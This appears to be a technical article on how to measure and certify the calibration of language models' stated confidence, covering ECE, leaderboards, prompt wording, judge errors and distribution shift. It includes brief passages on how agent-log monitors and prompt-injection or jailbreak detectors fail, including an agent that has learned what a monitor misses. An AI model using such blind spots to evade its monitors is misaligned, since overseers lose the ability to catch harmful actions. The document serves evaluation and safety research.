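# Calibration error and validity plots as evidence for a language model's stated confidence

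## What a calibration claim says and what certifying it requires

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about eighty of them, its 80% forecasts are well calibrated. To check a large language model the same way, an evaluator asks it questions, has it state the probability that each answer is correct, and marks the answers right or wrong. With enough questions, the evaluator can check whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence were right. Evaluation reports usually summarize the results in one number, most often the expected calibration error (ECE) or a close variant, where zero is perfect and larger values are worse.

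A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that something is true. Usually this is the probability that its own answer is correct, but it can be the probability of any named event, such as a piece of code containing a backdoor. Language models also compute internal probabilities for each next word, which most users never see. Those measure how likely the wording is rather than how likely a claim is to be true.

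Safety work relies on a model's stated confidence whenever people use it to make decisions. A developer may want a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is less than 60% sure. A hospital or a content moderation team may send doubtful cases to a human and let the confident ones through. A second model may read the log of an AI agent's work and estimate the probability that the agent did something harmful. Someone who sets an alarm to go off at 10% is trusting that, among logs given an estimate of 3%, roughly 3% involve harm.

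When a model's stated confidence decides which answers people review, overconfidence lets errors through unnoticed. Suppose a team lets answers skip human review when the model states at least 95% confidence, expecting at most one error in twenty. If only 80% of those answers are right, one in five is wrong, and no reviewer is there to catch the errors.

### The calibration gap and the true ECE

Perfect calibration has a short formal definition, which Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, write as

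$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

Perfect calibration is the condition E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where X is a question, f(X) is the confidence the model states on it, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The left side is the average of Y among all questions on which the model states a particular confidence. Because Y is always 1 or 0, this average is the share of those questions the model answers correctly. A perfectly calibrated model's share of correct answers equals its stated confidence at every confidence it uses.

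Real models are not perfectly calibrated. The calibration gap at a given stated confidence is the true share of correct answers minus that confidence. If a model is right on 70% of the questions where it states 90%, its gap there is −0.20. A negative gap means overconfidence, and a positive gap means underconfidence.

The true ECE averages these gaps over the whole population of questions, after dropping their signs:

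$$\text{true ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\big|.$$

ECE drops the signs of the gaps between confidence and accuracy because positive and negative gaps could otherwise cancel. Suppose a model states 0.60 on half its questions and gets 80% of them right, and states 0.90 on the other half and gets 70% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but each stated confidence is off by 0.20, so its true ECE is 0.20.

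ECE also does not measure discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of a hard exam right can have a true ECE of zero by stating "20%" on every question, but nobody could use that confidence to pick out the correct answers.

### An invented test of 600 answers

The following figures are invented. They describe a test in which a model answered 600 questions and only ever stated one of six confidences.

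| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 76 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 136 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 160 | 144 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 1.00 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Overall accuracy is 80.2% and mean confidence is 86.3%, so the model is overconfident by about six points on average. Most rows are off by four or five points. The last row, where the model stated certainty, is off by twenty points, and its accuracy is lower than in the row where the model stated 0.90.

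A reliability diagram plots this table, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis, observed accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point per row. The diagonal line where the two are equal marks perfect calibration. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here five points would fall below the diagonal and one slightly above, with the rightmost point far from the line. When a model states many different confidences, whoever draws the diagram first has to group neighbouring values, such as those from 0.80 to 0.90.

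The last two columns are labelled "observed" because they describe only these 600 answers. The calibration gap and the true ECE are properties of the population the questions came from, and another 600 questions from the same source would give somewhat different numbers. The row at 1.00 is a partial exception, because a perfectly calibrated model is never wrong when it states certainty. If the marking is sound, the sixteen wrong answers in that row rule out perfect calibration without any statistics, but they don't establish how far from perfect the model is.

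### A small estimate, a passed test and a certificate

Evaluators who want to reassure their readers tend to write one of three sentences: "The calibration error was 0.04," "We found no significant miscalibration," or "The calibration error is at most 0.08, with 95% confidence." Only the third is a certificate, which is an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. But the three sound alike, and reports switch between them within a paragraph.

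A reported calibration error of 0.04 is calculated from a sample of answers. The calculation can be correct and the result still a poor estimate of the true ECE, because chance and the choice of groups both affect it. With ten answers at a stated confidence of 0.95, the closest possible observed accuracies are 0.9 and 1.0, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05.

"We found no significant miscalibration" reports the result of a hypothesis test, which is poorly suited to certifying calibration because it assumes the model is perfectly calibrated and checks whether the data would then be surprising. In the 0.50 row of the table, the model got 22 of 40 answers right. If its true accuracy there were exactly 50%, it would get 22 or more right about one time in three, so the row passes. But if its true accuracy were 65%, a gap of 0.15, it would still get 22 or fewer right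 about one time in eight, which is not very surprising either. Forty answers are too few to reliably distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of 0.15, so a model with either gap could pass the test.

Worse, the test gets easier to pass as the evaluator collects less data, so a team that wanted to pass could ask very few questions.

Safety documents often make the same kind of claim about matters far from calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) (a system card is a developer's report on a model's testing at release) compares simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol to simulated conversations with its predecessor. OpenAI ran a standard test for differences between rates and found statistically significant changes in only two categories of disallowed content. That result is useful, but it does not show that the other categories stayed the same. A reader who needs to know how much worse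 they could have become needs an upper limit on the change.

A certificate supplies such a limit. It also works better with small samples, because the bound comes out large, perhaps "at most 0.35", and the reader can see how little the test established. The "95%" describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, the bound they computed would be at or above the true ECE in at least 95% of the repetitions. This guarantee is meaningful only if the evaluator names the population of questions and the prompt, draws the test questions from that population, and uses a procedure with a proven 95% guarantee.

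One obstacle to certifying calibration is the definition of true ECE. Suppose a model never states the same confidence twice, giving values such as 0.8314 on one question and 0.8297 on another. The evaluator then has only one answer at each value, which is not enough to estimate the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Rossellini and colleagues describe this problem as fundamental, and so not one that a better estimator will fix, citing earlier proofs that true ECE is hard both to estimate and to bound from above.

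In their example, a model states 75% on every question and is right 75% of the time, so its true ECE is zero. If it instead states 74.9% whenever it is right and 75.1% whenever it is wrong, each stated confidence changes by only 0.1 percentage points, and an evaluator who rounds to whole percentages would see no difference. But every answer at 74.9% is now correct and every answer at 75.1% is wrong, so the true ECE rises to about 0.38.

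That model is a mathematical construction, and we wouldn't expect to encounter it in practice, but a certificate based on no assumptions has to cover it too. A tester can avoid this requirement either by assuming something about how accuracy varies between neighbouring confidences, or by working with a model that uses only a few round figures, so that many answers share each figure. The invented test above takes the second approach.

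### What leaderboards print

The most visible calibration figures for current models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The model is prompted to give its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then judges whether the answer matches the known solution. The evaluators use the confidences and these judgments to compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE, so the two figures are not interchangeable. The RMS error is always at least as large as ECE when both are computed on the same groups.

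Early models did poorly on both accuracy and calibration. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89%, and o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83%. GPT-5, which came out after the benchmark, got 25.3% right with an error of 50%. The low accuracy is partly deliberate, because the organisers threw out candidate questions that models at the time could answer.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard carries newer scores. In late November 2026 its top entry stood at 54.80% accuracy with a calibration error of 39. These are some of the rows below it:

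| Entry | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second place | 46.50 ± 2.00 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 ± 1.96 | 51 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) | 46.12 ± 1.95 | none given |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 ± 1.95 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56 ± 1.92 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 ± 1.88 | 47 |

Scale Labs gives a margin of error for every accuracy and uses the margins to decide which models count as tied, but it gives none for calibration error. Each calibration error on the leaderboard is therefore a bare estimate in the previous section's sense, with no test or bound. This hardly matters for most rows, because chance does not produce an error of 50 on 2,500 questions, and a figure that high is credible without a certificate. It matters when someone wants to use a low figure as evidence of good calibration, and the entry with an error of 20 is the first near the top of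 the table for which this is a concern.

Calibration error shows little without the rest of the data. A model that stated 97% on every question and got 46% right would have a calibration error of about 51, which is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score. A model with the same accuracy that stated 66% on every question would score about 20. Neither hypothetical model has any discrimination. The second-placed entry may well discriminate much better, but its accuracy and calibration error cannot show that. Rising accuracy also lowers the error by itself. If a model always states 95%, its error falls from 92 to 45 as its accuracy rises from 3% to 50%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

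In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored far better on calibration than earlier models had. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Scale researchers Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. For o3, the random numbers gave a calibration error of 36, and the real confidences gave 34, which was not significantly better. For o1, the real confidences (83) were much worse than random ones (45). A reliability diagram with ten equal-width groups and error bars also showed no strong visual link between o3's confidence and its accuracy. The models differed in that o3 spread its confidences almost evenly over the scale, while o1 put most of them near the top. Han and colleagues point out that on an exam that models mostly fail, stating lower confidence on average is enough to lower the error.

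Scale Labs' leaderboard page also describes good calibration too loosely, as an average confidence similar to the model's accuracy. The model described earlier, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.90, would meet that description even though its confidence is off by 0.20 on every question. The published paper gives the stricter, correct definition, in which the model's accuracy on the questions where it states a given confidence must match that confidence.

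This matters mainly because miscalibration on HLE counts towards a safety ranking. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create HLE, runs a dashboard that ranks models for safety by a Risk Index. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as an average over six tests of hazardous behaviour, including miscalibration on HLE, help with dual-use biology, resistance to jailbreaks, and deception. A developer could therefore improve a model's ranking by getting it to state lower confidences across the board, even if the model became no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

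Accuracy is sometimes reported without calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page opens with accuracies of 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, the overview in Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* showed a top accuracy of 60.60 ± 3.00 on HLE-Diamond, a smaller refined version of the exam, with no calibration error beside it.

### What system cards print

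Developers' own documents give calibration less prominence still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on honesty, with sections on human feedback, factual questions, factual honesty across languages, and false premises. The card also has a section on HLE. No heading in its table of contents mentions calibration. The card may still report a calibration figure, but the headings indicate what the company expected readers to look for. The honesty section of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar list and adds MASK, which tests whether pressure can get a model to assert falsehoods deliberately. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six things it considers most important to know about the models' safety. They concern cyber capability, safeguards and testing, not stated confidence.

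Searching these documents for the word "calibration" can be misleading. When Anthropic credits Claude Sonnet 5 with better "calibration", it means how the model engages with potentially harmful requests, such as raising concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation, which doesn't involve probabilities. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI checks some of its own forecasts of how often a model will produce disallowed content against what happened, and finds a typical error of a factor of 1.2, but the model stated none of these forecasts.

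The cards do offer evidence about abstention. Anthropic found that on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net accuracy score. This helps someone decide which of the two to deploy, and it bears on the first of the uses above, where a model has to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. But abstaining is a yes-or-no choice, so counts of right, wrong and declined answers can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is worse at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong, or equally good at it but willing to answer at lower confidence. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would have to ask for a probability with each answer and compare the probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

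## Choosing the test questions and eliciting the confidence

Before asking a model for a probability with each answer, an evaluator has to decide what event the probability refers to, who judges whether it occurred, how to word the request and how long the model may reason before replying. Any of these choices can greatly change the same model's calibration error.

### What the confidence is about

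In most benchmarks, the model is asked how likely the answer it just gave is to be correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, instead target the model's expected success on a question, meaning the share of tries it would get right if it answered endlessly many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. To estimate the share, they had each model answer every question 100 times.

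Suppose a model gets a certain question right on 60% of tries. The ideal confidence about the question is 0.60. The ideal confidence about one particular answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The choice of target matters for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{question}} = \mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}_{\text{answer}}] - \text{average variance of correctness}.$$

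The variance on the 60% question is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that states 0.60 therefore has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if that confidence is scored against single answers, and zero if it is scored against the model's success rate.

ECE is less sensitive to this choice. If the model states its confidence before answering, the confidence can depend only on the question, so the true ECE is the same for both targets. Repeated tries only make the estimate less noisy. The ECE can differ between the targets when the model states its confidence after answering, because it can then give 0.90 on a try that went well and 0.20 on one that went badly. *CALIBER* (2026) asks the model before it reasons whether it can solve the question, and afterwards whether its answer is correct.

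Whether to test the model's confidence about a question or about its answer depends on the decision being made. Choosing which hard questions to send to a stronger model requires a confidence about the question, while deciding whether a person should check an answer requires a confidence about that answer.

A monitor that reads an AI agent's logs can state the probability that a log contains something harmful. Some evaluators convert this probability into confidence in the monitor's verdict, so that "3% likely to be harmful" becomes "97% confident that it is safe". This can hide errors. Suppose 6% of the logs scored at 3% are harmful, and so are all of the logs scored at 97%. The stated probability is three points too low in both groups. But if the groups are the same size, converting the probabilities to verdicts and pooling them gives 97% confidence and 97% accuracy, so the monitor appears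 perfectly calibrated.

### Who grades the answers

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free-form answers need a judge, and the judge is often another language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates: its sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. An evaluator can estimate both on a sample that people have also graded. If the true accuracy at some stated confidence is *a*, the accuracy the evaluator will observe on average is

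$$a \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - a)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.90, a perfectly calibrated model would show an accuracy of 0.96 where it states a confidence of 1.00, and 0.27 where it states 0.20. It would look overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and adding more questions would not correct this. On a very hard exam, the judge's errors can make an overconfident model's high confidences look less wrong than they are. If the model is right on 5% of questions, this judge will mark about 14% of its answers correct.

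*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which studies classifiers, points out that wrong test labels change each group's accuracy but not its average confidence. Correcting the ECE therefore requires only the average label error rate in each group, not a list of the wrong labels. But that rate may differ between groups, since a judge may make more mistakes on the hard questions where the model states low confidence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves judge errors that vary with difficulty to future work. It also finds that confidence intervals that ignore judge errors are too narrow.

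Human grading is laborious. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, had two people mark each free-form answer to about 420 general-knowledge questions and a third settle disagreements. During marking, they found two unsuitable questions and dropped them from nearly all of the analysis.

### Near-duplicate questions

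Suppose an evaluator produces 600 questions by rewording each of 100 originals in six ways. A model that gets one version wrong will probably get the other five wrong too, so the 600 answers provide far less evidence than 600 independent answers would. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per original and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With six versions and a correlation of 0.8, the 600 answers are equivalent to about 120 independent ones. A margin of error computed as if all 600 were independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

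Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found this problem in a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The prompts for one type of attack all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

When related questions are part of the design, the evaluator can account for them in the statistics. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests models on 100 source questions, each with versions in several languages. To compute its margins of error, it resamples the source questions and keeps all the versions of each one together. Repeated tries at the same question need to be grouped in the same way. Yang and colleagues, for example, collected 50,000 responses per model on a set of only 500 mathematics problems.

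### How to word the request

In 2025, after testing o3 on HLE, Han and colleagues at Scale gave it GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics word problems. It got 96.7% of them right but stated only 84% confidence on average, and its RMS calibration error was 24%. They then added a few words to the prompt, asking for an explanation of the confidence score as well as of the answer. The error fell to 9%, while accuracy was practically unchanged at 96.9%. o3 gave no explanation, despite the new instruction, but it stopped giving confidences in the lower half of the scale.

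Because RMS error squares the gaps, a small share of the answers could cause a drop of this size. If one answer in twenty is correct but has a stated confidence of 5%, and all the others are perfectly calibrated, the RMS error is about 21%. Changing the wording had no effect on the calibration error of o4-mini, o3-mini or o1, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that changing the prompt usually changes the answers as well as the confidences. This makes it hard to tell which change affected the result. An evaluator can avoid the problem by collecting the answers first and asking for the confidence in a separate call. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this, using a prompt that asks for only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. HLE collects the answer and confidence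 together, so the two procedures may give different results for the same model.

The evidence is mixed on how much the wording of a prompt affects stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of asking for confidence and finds a correlation of 0.126 between two of them, well below the 0.60 it set as the minimum for a stable quantity. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports more reassuring results on four question sets, where stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the prompt for the answer changed and 0.913 when the prompt for the confidence changed. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Some models in the first study have only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in the second study models of up to 32 billion were less consistent, especially when the prompt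 offered verbal options instead of numbers.

A model's stated confidence can vary even when the request is identical. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when Claude rated the same question repeatedly, the average standard deviation of its ratings was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a spread of 0.127, a stated 0.80 could easily have been 0.70 or 0.90. Averaging several replies reduces this noise, but results for averages don't apply to users who see a single reply.

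### Confidences cluster on a few round values

Models that can state their confidence as any whole number from 0 to 100 use very few of those numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions from three benchmarks and examined the models' stated confidence.

| Model | Most common confidence | Share of answers at that value | Share at the top three values | Distinct values used |
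|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

The most common confidence values were also too high. When Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100, only 79% of its answers were correct, much like the last row of the invented test.

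Part of this looks like a tendency to give round numbers rather than a judgment about the answer. When Dai and Wang asked for a confidence between 0 and 73, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 77% of the time. With a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly more efficiently than with the usual 0 to 100. A scale from 60 to 100 worked much worse, because the models' ratings clustered near the top.

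Clustering helps anyone who wants a certificate, because it puts many answers at the same confidence value. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of 3,136 answers, or about 1,300 times, which is plenty for estimating its accuracy at that value. Averaging several replies would reduce this benefit by spreading the answers across many values between the round ones.

Not every model's confidences cluster. On HLE, o3's were spread almost evenly, as the previous section described. Work on reasoning models suggests that training may also make clustering less common. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high on the wrong answers too. They call this starting distribution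 the model's confidence prior.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Its ECE fell, but its discrimination did not improve. Their explanation is that the model learns only from the confidences it happens to state. In their analysis, the push that training gives to a confidence value *i* is

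$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where π_i is the probability that the model states that value, u_i is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward. If the model states 0.30 once in a thousand responses, π_i is 0.001, and the push towards 0.30 is tiny even where 0.30 would be the right thing to say. So training mostly moves the model between a few high values.

The trained model's confidence still fell too little on harder questions. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. To correct this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples with confidences spread evenly over the scale before applying reinforcement learning. This improved both calibration and discrimination over 16 benchmarks. It also made the model use a wider range of confidences, which could make it harder to certify even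 if it is better calibrated.

### How long the model reasons first

Studies of reasoning length disagree about whether more reasoning helps. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) wrote 47 trick questions and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B three times under each of four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Including a partial test of a larger model, they made 1,368 calls and got 574 usable responses. They report an ECE of 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with a medium amount and 0.015 with the most, and suggest that brief reasoning can lock a model into a wrong answer.

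These ECEs cannot be right. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because dropping the signs of the gaps cannot make their average smaller. With the most reasoning, the model's mean confidence was about 0.98 and its accuracy about 0.74, so its ECE was at least 0.24, not 0.015. If we trust the accuracies and mean confidences, overconfidence roughly halved, from 0.49 with no reasoning to 0.25 with the most.

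Even that is uncertain, because 58% of the responses had no readable answer or confidence and were excluded. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that an unsure model may be more likely to hedge than to give a number. Any calibration test that discards unreadable replies could therefore be testing the model mainly on questions where it was sure enough to give a clear answer.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) covers tasks with several correct solutions, where longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence and better calibration. With short reasoning, confidence stayed high as the tasks got harder. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asks models questions about videos, including some questions that have no answer. Thinking first made one model 4 to 13 percentage points better at declining the unanswerable questions, but made another model worse. Cutting a third model's reasoning budget barely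 changed its calibration.

Because these effects are so inconsistent, a test at one reasoning budget is weak evidence about another. A developer who tests a model at its highest setting and sells it at a lower one has not tested the version customers use. Other settings can matter too, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Yang and colleagues varied the temperature and describe their results as broadly stable. But for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the trivia set TriviaQA, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.25 raised the Brier score of its stated confidence from 0.120 to 0.186, while its accuracy stayed at about 65%.

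### One model, seven question sets

The choice of questions can matter more than any of these settings. Yang and colleagues used the same prompt on seven question sets to ask gpt-oss-20b how likely it was to answer each question correctly. The ECE here compares the stated confidence with the model's success rate over 100 tries.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
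| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 500 | 95.7% | 0.005 |
| GSM8K | simple mathematics | 1,319 | 95.8% | 0.012 |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 1,000 | 84.4% | 0.073 |
| AIME | harder competition mathematics | 90 | 69.1% | 0.109 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 198 | 67.0% | 0.126 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 1,000 | 65.1% | 0.169 |
| SimpleQA Verified | obscure facts | 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.359 |

For the same model and prompt, a report could truthfully give an ECE of 0.005 if it covered only MATH-500, or 0.36, about 67 times as much, if it covered only SimpleQA.

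The low ECE on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the model knows its own abilities, because stating 95% on every question would have given an ECE of about 0.007. The model did lower its confidence on SimpleQA. Its mean confidence there was at most about 40%, since mean confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, but that was still far too high for a model that got 4% right. It ranked questions about equally well on both sets, with a rank correlation between stated confidence and success rate of 0.36 on MATH-500 and 0.33 on SimpleQA.

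Mixing question sets can hide poor calibration on one of them, because the ECE of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the ECEs of its parts. If 90% of a product's questions resemble MATH-500 and 10% resemble SimpleQA, the overall ECE would be at most 0.04, even though confidences on the SimpleQA-like questions would be off by 36 points on average. It also follows that if deployment really is some mixture of the sets an evaluator tested, its true ECE cannot exceed the highest true ECE among them, whatever the proportions.

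### From the test to deployment

Strictly, a calibration result applies to one model version, one prompt and one group of settings, on the population the test questions came from. Extending it to deployment requires a further argument, which can fail if the inputs in deployment differ from the test questions.

The event can become more or less common after a model is trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter trained on social media posts of which 20% were unsafe, then used when 35% are. If safe and unsafe posts each look the same as before, multiplying the odds of every prediction by (0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 2.15, corrects for the change. A post that the filter scores at 10% now has a 19% chance of being unsafe.

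For agent monitors, the shift would probably be much larger and in the opposite direction. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the logs are harmful, but only one in a thousand is harmful in deployment. By the same arithmetic, a log that the monitor scores at 90% in deployment has a less than 1% chance of being harmful.

The best evidence of how calibration changes with the inputs comes from guard models, which are classifiers, often language models themselves, that judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. Their confidence usually comes from internal probabilities rather than a stated number, so this evidence bears on stated confidence only indirectly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for judging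 prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE on individual datasets ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it classified very well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%, but had an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the replies. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr.

Newer guards are still miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares current guards on seven benchmarks held out from training. Its own model had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%, and the others ranged from 9.5% to 25.8%. Llama Guard 4, at 12.7%, did worse than Llama Guard 3. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guard's decision is correct, and the best of them had an average ECE of 20.6% on 13 unfamiliar datasets.

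*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows how expected calibration error (ECE) computed over attacks and harmless documents together can hide failures on the attacks. The study tested detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system inside a document. On one set of 60 harmful injections and 778 harmless documents, a detector had an ECE of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the injections alone.

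Biswas calls this severe miscalibration, but every input in an attacks-only test is an attack, so the attacks-only error is just the average distance between the detector's score and 1. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 7%, roughly the true share of attacks, would be almost perfectly calibrated and still have an attacks-only error of 0.93. The result does show that the detector gave most of these attacks scores near zero, which is not apparent from the ECE of 0.062.

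Thresholds also transfer badly from one set of prompts to another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated dataset. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but the detectors then missed a large share of some types of attack.

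The best support for extending a calibration result to deployment is a second test on deployment data. The team draws a random sample of real inputs, runs them with the prompt and settings the product uses, and has people grade the outcomes. If the result agrees with the benchmark, the benchmark is a reasonable stand-in until the model or its users change. Repairing calibration may take little data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples from the new population can recover most of the calibration lost in a shift. Checking calibration for a rare hazard takes far more. If one log in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 logs will contain one harmful log on average. A team can grade a larger share of the high-scoring logs and weight the results to compensate, but it still has to sample low-scoring logs, because any harm the model missed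 would be among them.

Random sampling doesn't show how a monitor will perform against adversaries, because an attacker searches for inputs that get a reassuring score and will use them however rare they are in ordinary traffic. A monitor could be well calibrated on a million random logs and still give 1% to every log from an agent that has learned what the monitor fails to detect. A relevant test has skilled people or models try to fool this particular monitor, with access to its scores and the chance to keep adapting, though the result still covers only the attacks they found.

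## Computing binned ECE, and its bias and variance at real sample sizes

After marking the answers, the evaluator has two values for each question: the model's stated confidence, and a 1 if the answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong. The calibration error computed from these values depends partly on how the evaluator groups the answers and how many there are. With a few hundred answers, the grouping and the number of answers can affect the result more than how well calibrated the model is.

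### The formula

The standard calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence.
2. In each bin, work out the mean confidence and the share of correct answers.
3. Subtract one from the other and drop the sign.
4. Average the results over the bins, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers.

With *n* answers in *B* bins, where bin *k* holds n_k answers with observed accuracy ȳ_k and mean confidence f̄_k, this is

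$$\text{plug-in ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar y_k - \bar f_k\big|.$$

The name "plug-in" comes from step 2. The definition of true ECE calls for the true accuracy at each confidence, which nobody knows, so the evaluator plugs in the observed accuracy of the bin. The formula for the root-mean-square variant, which Humanity's Last Exam uses, is

$$\text{plug-in RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big(\bar y_k - \bar f_k\big)^2}.$$

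The invented test of 600 answers has six stated confidences, so six bins are the natural choice. Multiplying each row's gap by its number of answers gives 2, 3, 4, 8, 8 and 16, which add up to 41, so the plug-in ECE is 41/600, or 0.068. The RMS error on the same bins is 0.086. The row at 1.00 accounts for most of the difference between the two. With 13% of the answers, it contributes 39% of the ECE but 73% of the sum of squares.

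### Where to put the bin edges

Most evaluators divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, rather than giving each stated confidence its own bin. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses ten such bins for stated confidence on HLE, GPQA and GSM8K. The main alternative is equal-count bins, made by sorting the answers by confidence and splitting the list into equal parts.

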